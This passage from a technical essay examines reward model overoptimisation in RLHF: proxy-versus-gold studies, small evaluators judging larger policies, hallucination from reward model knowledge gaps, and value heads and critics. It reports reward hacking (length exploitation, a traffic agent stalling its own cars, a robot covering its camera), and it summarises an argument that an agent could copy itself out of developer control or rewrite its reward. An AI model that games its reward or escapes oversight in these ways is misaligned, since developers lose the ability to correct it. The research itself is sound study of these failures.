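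Reinforcement learning changed the policy, which may have acquired distinctions that the proxy lacked. If those distinctions had caused much of the damage, reinforcement learning should have done worse than best-of-n at the same proxy score. Gao and colleagues found that the two methods looked broadly similar at matched proxy scores, and that reinforcement learning reached the higher peak.

This is therefore mainly a case of distribution shift, made worse by reward models that extrapolate badly. It is still unclear how much of the overoptimisation comes from missing distinctions. Larger proxies overoptimised less when trained on the same 90,000 comparisons, but this might be because their features captured more of what the gold model responds to, or only because they generalised better from the same labels. The earlier test with a richer encoder would be easy to run in Gao and colleagues'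 setup, because a gold model can label any number of answers. The test would label many answers from late in optimisation, refit both a 12-million-parameter proxy and a 3-billion-parameter one, and check whether the small proxy's error levels off well above the large one's.

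## A small reward model judging a larger policy

Best-of-n sampling can lower the gold score without changing the policy, so the gold-model curves are little evidence about policies whose world models become richer than their evaluators'. A more direct test keeps the reward model fixed and uses a larger policy. Larger language models generally represent more facts and finer distinctions. If much of the drop in gold score comes from distinctions the reward model lacks, larger policies should exploit the same reward model more easily.

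### Two policies against one proxy

Gao and colleagues tested this briefly by optimising two policies, with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, against the same 12-million-parameter proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL distance. In best-of-n, both policies therefore passed their peak at about the same number of samples. The gap between proxy and gold scores, which shows how far a policy is exploiting the proxy, was also nearly equal for the two policies.

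The results were similar with a 3-billion-parameter proxy, which is a more informative test because its size falls between those of the two policies. The 12-million-parameter proxy is a hundred times smaller than even the smaller policy, so both policies might already have outgrown it. The policy larger than the 3-billion-parameter proxy still did not exploit it noticeably more than the smaller policy did.

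Gao and colleagues found this surprising. They thought a larger policy might reach its peak at a shorter distance, or make better use of each training step. In fact the 6-billion-parameter policy moved a shorter distance in the same number of reinforcement learning steps. Their tentative explanation treats this kind of training as Bayesian updating. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the best possible policy gives each answer s a probability proportional to

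π₀(s) × e^(r(s)/λ),

where π₀ is the starting policy and r is the proxy's score. The size of the policy matters only through π₀. If a larger network simply imitates the human demonstrations more accurately, its answers start out better, but the proxy's errors are no easier to reach from there.

The experiment used only two policy sizes, a factor of five apart. Gao and colleagues also considered their models too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that their scaling laws might break down for models that could. The gold model's own size, 6 billion parameters, also limits what the experiment can show. If the larger policy had learned to exploit a difference that the gold model also could not detect, the gold score would not have fallen.

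The smaller gain for larger policies also appears at greater scale. *Does RLHF Scale?* (2024) reports that with a fixed 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average improvement from training fell from 4.4% to 1.9% as the policy grew from 9 billion to 200 billion parameters. The improvement also shrank with the study's other reward model, which had 200 billion parameters and was as large as the largest policy. The simpler explanation is that larger policies have less room to improve, rather than that the smaller reward model could not judge them well.

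### Why more capable agents can still do more damage

An earlier study, *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022), seems to contradict these results. It used four simulated environments with flawed rewards and varied the agents' abilities by changing network size, action precision, observation noise and training length. More capable agents often earned a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward. This happened with five of the nine proxy rewards, and with four the change came abruptly, once the agents' ability passed some threshold.

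In one traffic simulation, the true aim was short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. A larger network learned to keep the cars it controlled stationary, which let the other cars go faster. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute. Pan and colleagues call this an ontological misspecification, meaning that the proxy and the true reward use different quantities to capture the same concept. The mistake is in the designers' formula. Speed and commuting time are both well defined in the simulator whatever the agent learns, so this is not an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense.

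Both sets of results can hold because the studies made different comparisons. Gao and colleagues compared policies at the same distance from their starting points, whereas Pan and colleagues let each agent optimise as far as its abilities allowed. A more capable agent may do more damage simply because it optimises further.

The flaws probably also differed in how much skill it takes to exploit them. If a proxy overrates long answers, a policy of 1.2 billion parameters can exploit that as easily as one of 6 billion, since both can write at length. But an agent has to discover that blocking its own cars can speed up the rest, and a small network may never do so. This difference in skill would also explain the abrupt changes. If this explanation is right, the equal gaps that Gao and colleagues found give no reassurance about flaws that neither of their policies could find.

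In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) tested a wider range of policies, training language models of 0.6, 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters to write stories, with a fixed judge of 4 billion parameters. The judge compared two stories by the current policy, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the one the judge preferred. A separate 32-billion-parameter judge, trained on preferences inferred from Reddit votes, served as the gold evaluator.

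The 4-billion-parameter judge had two versions, one that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict and one that gives only the verdict. With the reasoning judge, larger policies started to decline sooner. The 8-billion-parameter policy reached the highest peak, but at about step 130 of roughly 460. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at about step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end. With the answer-only judge, larger policies did better, and the largest peaked at step 450.

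The second pattern makes it hard to believe that large policies outgrow small judges, although the first is what one would expect if they did. Both versions of the judge started from the same 4-billion-parameter model and learned from labels by the same gold judge, so if that model lacked capacity, both should have suffered. The reasoning judge was even more accurate than the other on held-out pairs of stories. Its failure seems to depend on how it was trained or how it reaches its verdicts, but the experiment cannot separate these because the two versions also had different training methods. Raychev and colleagues also counted training steps, not KL distance, so the larger policies may have peaked sooner because they changed more with each step.

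The gold evaluator is also somewhat suspect, because it is an answer-only judge from the same model family and may share blind spots with the answer-only judges it favours. When the policy and the answer-only judge each had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the policy's stories at its peak opened with the same line. A different, larger judge preferred stories from policies trained with answer-only judges in 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance.

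Larger judges generally trained better policies. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best judge tested was an answer-only judge with 14 billion parameters, so extra capacity still helped when the judge was already larger than the policy. But the highest average rating went to an 8-billion-parameter policy trained by an answer-only judge half its size. A simple formula with terms for policy size, judge size and judge type accounted for 95% of the variation in ratings across 16 configurations. So few configurations provide only modest evidence, but the formula leaves little variation that could be explained by a sudden change when the policy becomes larger than its judge.

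*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, gives one reason why larger evaluators help. Policies trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise their reward by writing longer answers, while answer length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The smaller model can surely distinguish a long answer from a short one, but it rewarded length too much, an error that better labels could correct.

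### Starting the reward model from the policy

Parameter counts are a crude measure of what a model knows. *Llama 2* (2023) describes a more direct way to address knowledge. Meta started its reward models from checkpoints of the chat model and replaced the output layer that predicts the next word with one that returns a score, so that the reward model "knows" what the chat model knows. Meta's researchers argued that an information mismatch between the two could otherwise lead the reward model to favour hallucinations, meaning confident answers with invented content.

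OpenAI had made nearly the opposite choice a year earlier for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) used reward models of only 6 billion parameters, even for a policy with 175 billion. The smaller size saved computation. OpenAI had also found that training a 175-billion-parameter reward model could be unstable, which made it less suitable for providing the starting weights of the value function, the network that predicts future reward during training.

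The mismatch did not prevent a large improvement. Human labellers preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. InstructGPT also invented facts less often, but OpenAI measured this on tasks such as summarisation, where the prompt contains the relevant facts. A reward model can check a summary against the prompt without other knowledge of the subject. The improvement was small on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that the model has to answer from its own knowledge. Some of these gains also came from training on human demonstrations, which did not involve the reward model. InstructGPT's success is therefore only weak evidence that a knowledge gap is harmless.

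### What a reward model does with facts it does not know

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the gap experimentally in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They propose that a network cannot learn to answer questions that depend on facts it lacks, but can still lower its training loss on them by making the best blind guess, the single prediction that best fits the labels of all the unfamiliar examples. When it is later given an unfamiliar question, it makes the same guess.

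To test this on reward models, they fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, the smallest model in Meta's series, to predict whether an answer to an exam or trivia question was correct. They judged how unfamiliar each question was by how badly the original model did on it. Half of the familiar training examples had correct answers and half had wrong ones. The unfamiliar examples all had correct answers for one reward model and wrong answers for another. As new questions became less familiar, both models' predictions depended less on whether the answer was right. The first model's scores drifted towards 1 and the second's towards 0.

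This is a missing distinction in the strict sense, because the reward model cannot tell right answers from wrong ones when it doesn't know the fact in question. It gives both the average of their labels, as the evaluator in the proof example did.

A second experiment tested how this error affects the policy. Kang and colleagues trained policies to write short biographies and plot summaries, with a reward of +2 for each true fact and −3 for each false one. An automatic fact-checker was too slow to score every answer during training, so they used it to label examples for two reward models. The standard one learned from answers by GPT-3.5, a stronger OpenAI model. The other, which they call conservative, learned from answers by Llama 2 7B itself.

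| Share of stated facts that were true | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 47% | 45% |
| Trained with the standard reward model | 53% | 54% |
| Trained with the conservative reward model | 64% | 80% |

On unfamiliar subjects, the standard reward model gave scores far above the true ones, and its policy stated many more false facts than the conservative model's policy. The two policies stated about the same number of true facts. The conservative model's advantage came from its training examples, not from greater knowledge. Llama 2 7B mostly gets things wrong when it writes about unfamiliar subjects, so a reward model with the same gaps in knowledge is trained on examples that pair such subjects with low scores. It therefore predicts low scores when it can't judge the facts, and the policy learns to leave out what it would otherwise have made up.

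The policy also started from Llama 2 7B, so it was no better informed than its evaluator. An invented example shows what could change with a better-informed policy. Suppose a true claim earns 2 points and a false one loses 3. A claim with probability q of being true then earns 2q − 3(1 − q) = 5q − 3 points on average, which is positive when q is above 0.6. Suppose also that, among claims the evaluator cannot check, 80% of a strong model's are true and 20% of a weak model's are. An evaluator trained on the strong model's answers then gives every such claim +1, and one trained on the weak model's answers gives −2.

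| Policy | Chance the claim is true | True value of the claim | Score after training on the strong model's answers | Score after training on the weak model's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the fact | 95% | +1.75 | +1 | −2 |
| Guesses | 20% | −2 | +1 | −2 |

The first evaluator rewards guessing. The second stops it, but would also train a policy that has learned the fact to withhold it. No setting of the blind guess works for both the policy that is guessing and the one that has learned the fact, because the evaluator cannot distinguish them. Kang and colleagues' remedy worked well because their policy's unfamiliar claims were mostly guesses.

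Judging by the numbers, a small reward model trained on a larger policy's answers also seems to be in the same position as the standard one. It sees many true statements that it cannot check, so it learns to treat unfamiliar details as credible. It continues to do so if training or a harder set of questions later leads the policy to guess more. Meta's practice of starting the reward model from the chat model therefore looks sensible, though for a slightly different reason from the one Meta gave. The two models then have the same gaps in knowledge, but the reward model's blind guess will be low only if the labelled answers also come from a model with those gaps and the labellers catch the mistakes.

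Human raters often miss invented answers, which suggests a rival explanation for why models produce them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) attributes them to raters who prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A reward model trained on those raters' choices learns the same preference, and might do so even if it encoded every relevant fact. This cannot explain Kang and colleagues' results, because their labels came from a fact-checker that did not favour confident answers. In commercial training, where people supply many of the labels, the raters' preference and gaps in the reward model's knowledge probably both contribute, and a better-informed reward model would remove only the second cause.

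### Labels from a weaker model

A small evaluator can also act as a teacher, by labelling the data from which a larger reward model learns. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied this at OpenAI as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on true labels, used it to label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. Their measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered,

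(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor),

where each term is an accuracy and the ceiling is that of the larger model when trained on true labels. If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 75%, a student that recovers a tenth of the gap scores 61.5%.

On standard language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On the preference data behind ChatGPT's reward models, students usually recovered about 10% and almost never more than 20%, even when the supervisor was not much smaller than the student. These models are several generations old, and the experiment measured the larger reward model's accuracy but did not train a policy against it. It is useful today mainly as evidence of the kind of errors a weaker judge makes.

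Random errors would be fairly harmless, because they raise the number of labels a student needs without limiting what it can learn. Suppose a labeller picks the worse of two answers 30% of the time, at random. With enough labels, the student learns that the better answer wins 70% of the time, and it makes no mistakes if it always chooses the likelier winner.

Systematic errors in the supervisor's labels limit how much the student can improve. If the supervisor always prefers a fluent falsehood to a clumsy truth, the student learns the same preference from more labels. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data, fitting a weak model's labels should reproduce the weak model exactly and recover none of the performance gap between it and the strong model. Students do better in practice because they see limited data and bring useful concepts from their earlier training.

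When the supervisor was much smaller than the student, the student's accuracy on the preference data often rose and then fell well before it had seen every example once. The student could not have been memorising noise in examples it had not yet seen, so it must have been learning patterns in the supervisor's mistakes. These systematic errors dominated, and they make labels from a weaker model worse than labels with only random errors.

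The larger models often represented the right distinctions even when training on weak labels did not get the models to use them. On a set of language tasks, Burns and colleagues used true labels to train a linear classifier on a large model's activations, and it reached 72% accuracy. After they fine-tuned the model on weak labels, a new classifier of the same kind reached 78%, compared with 82% for a model fine-tuned on true labels throughout. On the preference data, they first trained the student to predict the text of the answers, without showing it which ones people preferred. This raised the recovered share of the gap by 10 to 20 percentage points. Some of that gain may reflect the quality of the texts, since people or stronger models wrote some of them.

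When the reward model cannot make a distinction at all, the limit is stricter, because no labels can remove it, as the proof example showed. This limit does not depend directly on network size. A small network with an answer key can make the distinction on questions where a much larger network without the key cannot, which may be why parameter counts predict so little in the policy-size experiments.

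A small reward model may make a systematic error even though it represents the relevant difference, because it gives that difference too little weight. Training on better labels would then help. Some newer results on preference data suggest this. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) used reward models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters to supervise ones of 8 billion. On a dataset of safety preferences, the student recovered 1,538% of the gap between the small model and a large one trained on true labels. The percentage was so high because the gap was tiny, about a fifteenth of the student's gain. Since the large model trained on true labels was hardly better than the small one, the small one cannot have been missing much that it could have learned from those labels.

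When Le and colleagues tested the same student on a different set of safety preferences, it did slightly worse than its small teacher. They suspect that fine-tuning on weak labels shifts the larger model's features towards quirks of the training dataset. Adding a penalty for moving the activations away from those of the original model generally improved transfer. In one case, it raised the student's advantage over its teacher on a new dataset from 0.6 to 4.4 percentage points. This fits their suspicion and suggests that a large reward model can lose useful distinctions it had before training.

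For preferences between answers, the evidence that small evaluators make systematic errors and transfer poorly is clearer than the evidence that there are distinctions they cannot make. With facts, however, a reward model that has never read about someone cannot learn where that person was born from any number of labels about other people. Kang and colleagues found that the policy made up facts where the reward model lacked such knowledge.

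## Value heads trained alongside the policy

The reward models in these experiments stayed frozen while a policy trained against them. PPO normally also trains a second evaluator, called a value model or critic, on each batch of the policy's new answers. The critic's output layer is the value head. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the fixed reward model gives training a stable target, while the critic follows the changing policy by estimating how much reward to expect from each point in an answer.

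### How a value head is used

Suppose a policy answers maths problems one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and receives a reward R of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. At each token, the value head predicts V(s), the chance that the policy will finish correctly, where s is the problem plus the text so far. Once the answer is complete, each token gets an advantage, which is R − V(s) in the simplest version. Training on each batch of answers makes tokens with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, and moves the value head's predictions closer to the rewards the answers received.

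An out-of-date value head does less harm than one might expect. Say the policy tries algebra and geometry equally often at some point, and algebra leads to a correct answer 90% of the time and geometry 50%. The correct prediction is V = 0.7. On average, the push towards algebra is proportional to

(0.9 − V) − (0.5 − V) = 0.4,

so V cancels out. A value head still predicting 0.2, from a time when the policy was weaker, would produce the same average push. The individual updates would vary about two and a half times as much, so learning would be slower. A reward model that overrated geometry by 0.5, on the other hand, would reverse the push. For this reason, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Value Models Back*, consider value models resistant to reward hacking even when they are imperfect.

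The cancellation only works if V is simply subtracted from the outcome. PPO usually computes advantages by a method called generalised advantage estimation,

A_t = δ_t + λδ_{t+1} + λ²δ_{t+2} + …, where δ_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

If λ is 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, leaving R − V(s_t). If λ is below 1, predictions about later tokens partly replace the real outcome. This makes the updates less noisy but also lets errors in V change which tokens training favours. At the common setting of λ = 0.95, a reward that arrives 100 tokens later is weighted at 0.6% of its size.

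### A bad starting point

In language-model training, the value model is often a separate network that starts as a copy of the reward model, since both turn text into a single number. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) found in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* that starting from this copy could ruin training on long reasoning. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) and used a rule-based check of the final answer as the reward. Under ordinary PPO, the model's answers soon became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

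The check did not favor short answers, so Yuan and colleagues looked at the advantages instead. The reward model had learned to score only complete answers, and it gave unfinished ones lower scores the earlier they broke off. As a value model, it therefore predicted a higher reward with almost every new token, whatever the token was, and the advantage formula counted each rise as progress. Early tokens got the most inflated advantages, and the policy learned to stop sooner.

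This was distribution shift, because the reward model had never been given labels for unfinished answers. Yuan and colleagues supplied those labels through value pretraining. They froze the policy, had it write answers, and trained the value model to predict each answer's reward from every position in it. They stopped when the value model's error and explained variance (the share of the variation in rewards that its predictions account for) had settled. When they then trained the policy, its answers no longer collapsed in length.

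They also set λ to 1 for the value model's targets and kept it slightly lower for the policy's advantages. With both changes, accuracy on AIME rose from 5.6% to 41.9%. GRPO, a popular method that compares each answer with others to the same problem instead of using a value model, reached 35.8%.

The share of the gain that came from value pretraining is harder to determine. A run with pretraining but without separate λ settings scored 29.4%. Its AIME scores match those of a run with both λ settings at 1, so it probably differed from ordinary PPO in λ as well as in pretraining. No run had separate settings without pretraining. Another test varied only the amount of pretraining. After 100 steps of policy training, accuracy was 20.6% with 50 steps of value pretraining, 30.1% with 100 and 25.1% with 150. Yuan and colleagues suspect overfitting in the run with the most pretraining.

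Their paper also argues that any value function can be used to compute the policy's advantages without adding bias. That is true of the subtracted prediction, but not of the later predictions used in place of the outcome when λ is below 1. The collapse in answer length is an example of the bias these later predictions can cause.

Later systems adopted the repair, with *VAPO* (2025) making both changes. *T1* (2026), which trains agents to work in a computer terminal, uses a full-size critic and trains it for one pass over the tasks before the policy takes its first step. The critic's learning rate is 15 times the policy's. A value model that trains alongside the policy can still lag badly if it learns too slowly. In *T1*'s trial runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, raising the ratio of critic to policy learning rate from 10 to 20 lifted explained variance from −39, far worse than a constant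 guess, to +0.11.

### Refitting on old answers

Even a critic that learns quickly will lag behind the policy if its data is old. Large training systems often run asynchronously, with some machines writing answers while others update the policy. By the time an answer is used for training, the policy may be many versions ahead of the one that wrote it. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) shows that ordinary refitting then drives the critic towards the older policy's expected reward. The gap between the old and new policies' values was largest near the start of an answer, where small differences in behaviour had the most remaining text over which to add up.

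The standard correction is importance weighting, applied here to single tokens instead of pairs of answers. But over a long answer, it multiplies so many ratios that the final reward almost disappears from the critic's target. Zhao and colleagues apply the weights to only a limited number of tokens after each position, and use the reward the answer received for the rest. On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of web research, their method scored a relative 9.8% higher than the best of five methods that corrected only the policy's update. Training stayed stable with answers from 50 updates earlier.

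The result shows that correcting for old data helps, but it doesn't show how much harm a stale baseline does. As the algebra example showed, a baseline that is merely out of date adds noise without changing the average direction of training. The new method also replaces the outcome with its corrected estimates when it computes advantages, and the improvement may have come from that replacement.

### Freezing the value model

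Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pretrain Value, Not Reward*, go further and freeze the value model before training the policy. Their method, Decoupled Value Policy Optimization (DVPO), first trains the value model on scored answers from several language models. The value model also receives the policy's sample answers to other questions, which identify the policy being scored.

With Llama 3 8B Instruct as the starting policy, DVPO scored 39.2 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests, compared with 36.3 for PPO. When training started from the base version of the model, the scores were almost equal, at 11.8 and 11.7. DVPO also used 30–40% less memory. Freezing the value model did not do much harm in these fairly short runs.

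Refitting a critic adds information about the policy even when the reward for every finished answer stays the same, because the value of a half-finished answer depends on how the policy would finish it, and that changes during training. Huang and colleagues argue that refitting adds no information, because the critic's targets come from a fixed reward model. Their formal result assumes that the frozen model's predictions stay close to the current policy's true values, and a stale model is one for which this assumption fails. They acknowledge that the frozen model's guidance may fail if the policy changes a great deal.

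DVPO also uses the frozen value model's output as the advantage, with no other reward during training, whereas PPO subtracts the critic's prediction from a separate reward. Errors in DVPO's value model therefore don't cancel as they do in PPO, so the policy can overoptimise against it, as it can against a frozen reward model.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this danger more directly in *Unlocking the Critic*. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy and a critic on maths problems with known answers, using about 560,000 labelled attempts. They then froze the critic and continued training the policy with the critic's final prediction as the only reward.

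The critic gave longer answers lower scores, even among equally correct answers to the same problem. In an early run that used its raw score, the policy shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps, and accuracy fell by 17 points. Li and colleagues then subtracted an estimate of the length bias. The best run rose from 21.2% to 29.2% on AIME 2026, above the 25.0% peak of ordinary PPO with correct labels, but ended at 16.2%. Its answers had become a third longer, and by the end a typical one contained its conclusion 68 times, up from about twice at the start.

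To solve this, they turned the corrected score into a pass or fail, using a threshold fitted once on 512 answers. Raising a score further above the threshold then earned no extra reward. Three runs of more than 300 steps stayed stable, and the one they tested most fully averaged 41.1% on four benchmarks, compared with 41.8% for PPO with correct labels. The starting policy already scored 40.0%, so this tested a modest amount of further learning.

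Li and colleagues also measured how the frozen critic's performance changed during training. In the stable runs, its ability to rank correct answers above incorrect ones showed no significant decline. Its threshold became less accurate more quickly. At the start, the critic passed 0.5 to 1 percentage point more answers than were correct, and by step 300 the excess was about 5 points. Since the critic could still rank the answers, its features still captured the difference between correct and incorrect ones. Refitting the threshold on a few hundred fresh labels would probably have removed most of the excess.

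Ranking got worse in the run that peaked at 29.2%. By then, only 2% of the policy's answers finished within the length limit, down from 36% earlier, and the critic had learned from a very different mix of answers.

### Telling the value model about the policy

A value model could also keep up with the policy without retraining if it received a description of the policy's current ability. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *V0*, built one that takes as input 256 recent questions and whether the policy answered each correctly, then predicts the policy's chance of success on a new question. When the policy improves, its record changes, and so does the prediction.

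Zhang and colleagues compared V0 with a conventional value model that they refitted at every step, using three policies during training. In one test, the models predicted at which of two points in training a policy did better on the same question. V0 was right 88–96% of the time, the conventional model 55–68%, and a new value model trained from scratch at every step 79–88%.

On questions that were in neither model's training data, V0 was moderately good at predicting which ones a policy would get right, while the conventional model was close to chance. Much of the conventional model's apparent skill must therefore have come from memorizing particular questions. A value head can track its policy's performance closely on familiar problems and still have learned little about what the policy can do.

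V0 predicts before the policy writes anything, so it cannot identify which step of an answer helped. *V0.5* (2026) uses V0 as a baseline during training without updating V0's weights.

Shan and colleagues estimate value partway through an answer. Their critic writes out its reasoning before giving a score from 0 to 10, and its prompt includes the policy's size and recent average reward. Adding this information lowered the trained critic's squared error from 0.058 to 0.051. The critic still trains alongside the policy, so this information only supplements refitting.

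GPT-5, a much stronger model, had an error of 0.129 on the same task even with the description, and 0.164 without it. It is surely better at mathematics than the 8-billion-parameter policy whose success it was predicting. But the policy may usually fail on some problems that GPT-5 solves easily, and greater skill at mathematics is not enough to identify them. A value model therefore needs information about the policy's weaknesses in addition to the subject knowledge that helps a reward model.

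Shan and colleagues trained conventional critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed policy, and all had similar errors. They attribute this to the critics having to produce a value in one pass, without intermediate reasoning. Critics that reasoned before giving a value had lower errors at every size and improved as they grew. The policy trained with the reasoning critic averaged 51.9% on six maths benchmarks, compared with 50.4% when trained with a conventional pretrained critic.

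### Value heads that share the policy's world model

*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) describes MuZero, a game-playing agent from DeepMind that uses three networks. The first turns the agent's observations into an internal state. The second predicts how each possible move would change that state and what reward it would bring. The third takes the state and outputs both a policy and a value. Training adjusts all three together so that their predictions match the moves, rewards and returns the agent later records.

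Training the value head alongside the policy limits the effects of representation drift. If an update changes what a direction in the internal state means, the value head's errors on the new state immediately start to correct the head. The shared state can also learn distinctions it lacked. If the network represents two positions the same way but they lead to different rewards, the resulting errors train the state to separate them. In language-model training, a separate critic avoids the effects of drift in the policy's activations more simply, by reading the text and forming its own features.

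MuZero also uses its value head to choose moves. It searches through possible futures in its learned model and uses the value head to evaluate the positions it reaches, instead of playing random games to the end (*What model does MuZero learn?*, 2023). Unlike AlphaGo, it therefore cannot correct a mistaken value estimate until it has played the moves.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that this delay could be disastrous in more powerful agents. Such an agent would judge a plan by its learned value function before carrying it out. Training makes the value function approximate the real reward in familiar situations, but the two diverge in unfamiliar ones, and an inventive planner will keep thinking of unfamiliar plans. If a plan turns out badly, the reward corrects the value function only afterwards, which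 is too late if the agent has already copied itself out of its developers' control or rewritten its own reward function.

Byrnes's main example is the many people who avoid an addictive drug they have never tried, although taking it would feel rewarding. Their learned values lead them to reject the plan, so they never get the reward that would change those values. Some people who are already addicted take medicine that blocks the drug's pleasant effects, in effect editing their own reward to fit their values.

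The problem gets worse as the world model grows. When the model forms a new concept, the value function has to give it some value before any reward has depended on it. For example, a cleaning robot might get its reward from a camera pointed at the floor. At first its world model has only one concept, a floor that looks clean. Later it learns to represent the floor and the camera image separately. Both have predicted the reward equally well so far, so the robot's experience doesn't determine which one it should use to judge a plan. Whether a plan to cover the camera with a photograph of a clean floor scores well depends on how the network happens to generalise. This is close to Armstrong's model splintering, and the agent acts on the resulting score.

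The error is more serious if experience cannot correct it before it does lasting harm. In a game, a bad evaluation leads to a few losses. Byrnes's argument requires an agent that can form plans with effects its developers cannot reverse, and he supports it with reasoning and analogy rather than a trained system that behaves this way. The argument applies much less directly to value models in language-model PPO, because developers normally discard the critic after training and the policy never uses it to generate text.

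### The reward behind the value

Joint training keeps a value head up to date with the policy and with its own features, but the head still learns to predict the reward it is given, including any errors in that reward. In the earlier proof example, the reward model gave sound and flawed proofs the same score of 0.9. A value head that shared the policy's internal state would have the features to separate them, but training would not teach it to do so, because predicting 0.9 every time would match the reward exactly. Every advantage would be zero. If the share of sound proofs then fell from 90% to 10%, the value head's error would stay at zero. Explained variance and similar measures compare predictions with the reward, so they cannot detect errors in the reward itself.

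Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Flip Side of RLHF*, try to use the value head to improve the reward model as well. They add a value head to the reward model and refit the head on each batch to predict the average score of the policy's current answers to a prompt. They then train the reward model further, using answers that score clearly above the prediction as positive examples and answers that score clearly below it as negative ones. This raised the reward model's average accuracy on six benchmarks from 76.0% to 77.3%, without new human labels.

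The labels still come from the reward model's own scores, so the method mostly strengthens judgements the model already makes, and it could strengthen mistaken ones. It would not help with the proofs, because they all score 0.9, the value head predicts 0.9, and the method discards a prompt unless some of its answers score above the prediction and others below it.

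## Reward models and classifiers that read a policy's internal states

MuZero's value head reads an internal state that changes throughout training, but the head trains at the same time and can adjust. A reward model or classifier fitted only once to a policy's activations can become less accurate as the policy's representations drift.

### A rotation that changes only the score

Suppose a policy represents each proof by two numbers. Sound proofs are at (1, 4) and flawed ones at (−1, 4), so the first number encodes whether a proof is sound and the second encodes something all proofs share. A developer fits a linear scorer that returns the first number, then accepts any proof that scores above zero.

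The features x affect the policy's choice of words only through the dot product u·x, where u is the weight vector of the policy's own output layer. Suppose further training rotates both x and u by the same angle θ. This leaves u·x unchanged, so the policy writes exactly what it wrote before. But the scorer's weights have not changed, so it now gives a sound proof a score of cos θ − 4 sin θ and a flawed one a score of −cos θ − 4 sin θ.

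| Rotation | Score of a sound proof | Score of a flawed proof | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | −1 | Ranking and cutoff both work |
| 30° | −1.13 | −2.87 | Ranking works, but the cutoff rejects both |
| 90° | −4 | −4 | The proofs tie |
| 180° | −1 | 1 | The ranking is reversed |

The gap between the two scores is 2 cos θ, which shrinks slowly at first, while their midpoint, −4 sin θ, shifts immediately. A modest rotation can therefore make a cutoff useless without changing the ranking. At 30°, a pass-or-fail filter would reject every proof, but best-of-n would still work because it needs only the ranking. Reinforcement learning methods that compare each answer with others to the same prompt would also still work, because a shift common to all the answers cancels.

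Rotating the scorer's weights by θ, or refitting it on the new activations for the original proofs, would repair it completely. The refit can use the original labels because the proofs have not changed.

The policy in this example has learned nothing, so representation drift can happen without any growth in the policy's world model, even though it is the lag that most resembles de Blanc's crisis. The missing map from new states to old ones is also just the reverse rotation. Real training is unlikely to change activations in such a simple way, and whether it moves them far enough to matter would have to be measured.

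### R2M

Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, describe a reward model called R2M that reads the policy's hidden states and keeps adjusting to them. (They are a different team from the developers of DVPO.) R2M adds an attention module to an ordinary reward model. The module uses the reward model's own feature vector for the text, H, to pick out relevant information from the policy's last-layer hidden states at every token, and returns a second vector, Ĥ. The scoring head then receives the mixture

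ωH + (1 − ω)Ĥ, with ω = max(½ + ½ cos(πt/T), Ω),

where t is the current training step and T the total number of steps. At the start ω is 1, so the policy's states have no influence. It falls to a floor Ω of 0.6 or 0.7, depending on the policy, a little before the halfway point. R2M therefore always gives more weight to the text than to the policy's states.

After each policy update, R2M updates its attention module and scoring head using the policy's latest hidden states. Its language model stays frozen, so the update takes little compute. R2M trains on groups of answers to the same prompt, treating the highest-scoring answer in each group as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. A second loss spreads the scores in each group further apart. Huang and colleagues added it because answers become more alike late in training, and a reward model then gives them nearly identical scores.

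The R2M experiments covered dialogue and summarisation. The dialogue policy was LLaMA3-8B-Instruct, measured by its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2. In that benchmark, a judge model compares the policy's answers with a reference model's, and a correction removes the advantage of long answers. For summarisation, GPT-4 compared a smaller policy's summaries with reference summaries. The table gives results with RLOO, a reinforcement learning method similar to GRPO.

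| Reward model | Dialogue win rate | Summarisation win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 22.9% | 42.3% |
| Frozen | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Only the scoring head updated | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |
| R2M with the added module left untrained | 24.4% | 50.6% |
| R2M with noise in place of hidden states | 25.4% | not reported |

R2M also became better at predicting preferences. On 1,024 test pairs, the frozen reward model matched the preference label 72.3% of the time. Before training, R2M matched it only 68.3% of the time when it read the states of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen policy and 69.2% when it read those of the LLaMA policy, so the new module initially lowered accuracy. After training, these figures rose to 77.4% and 78.6%.

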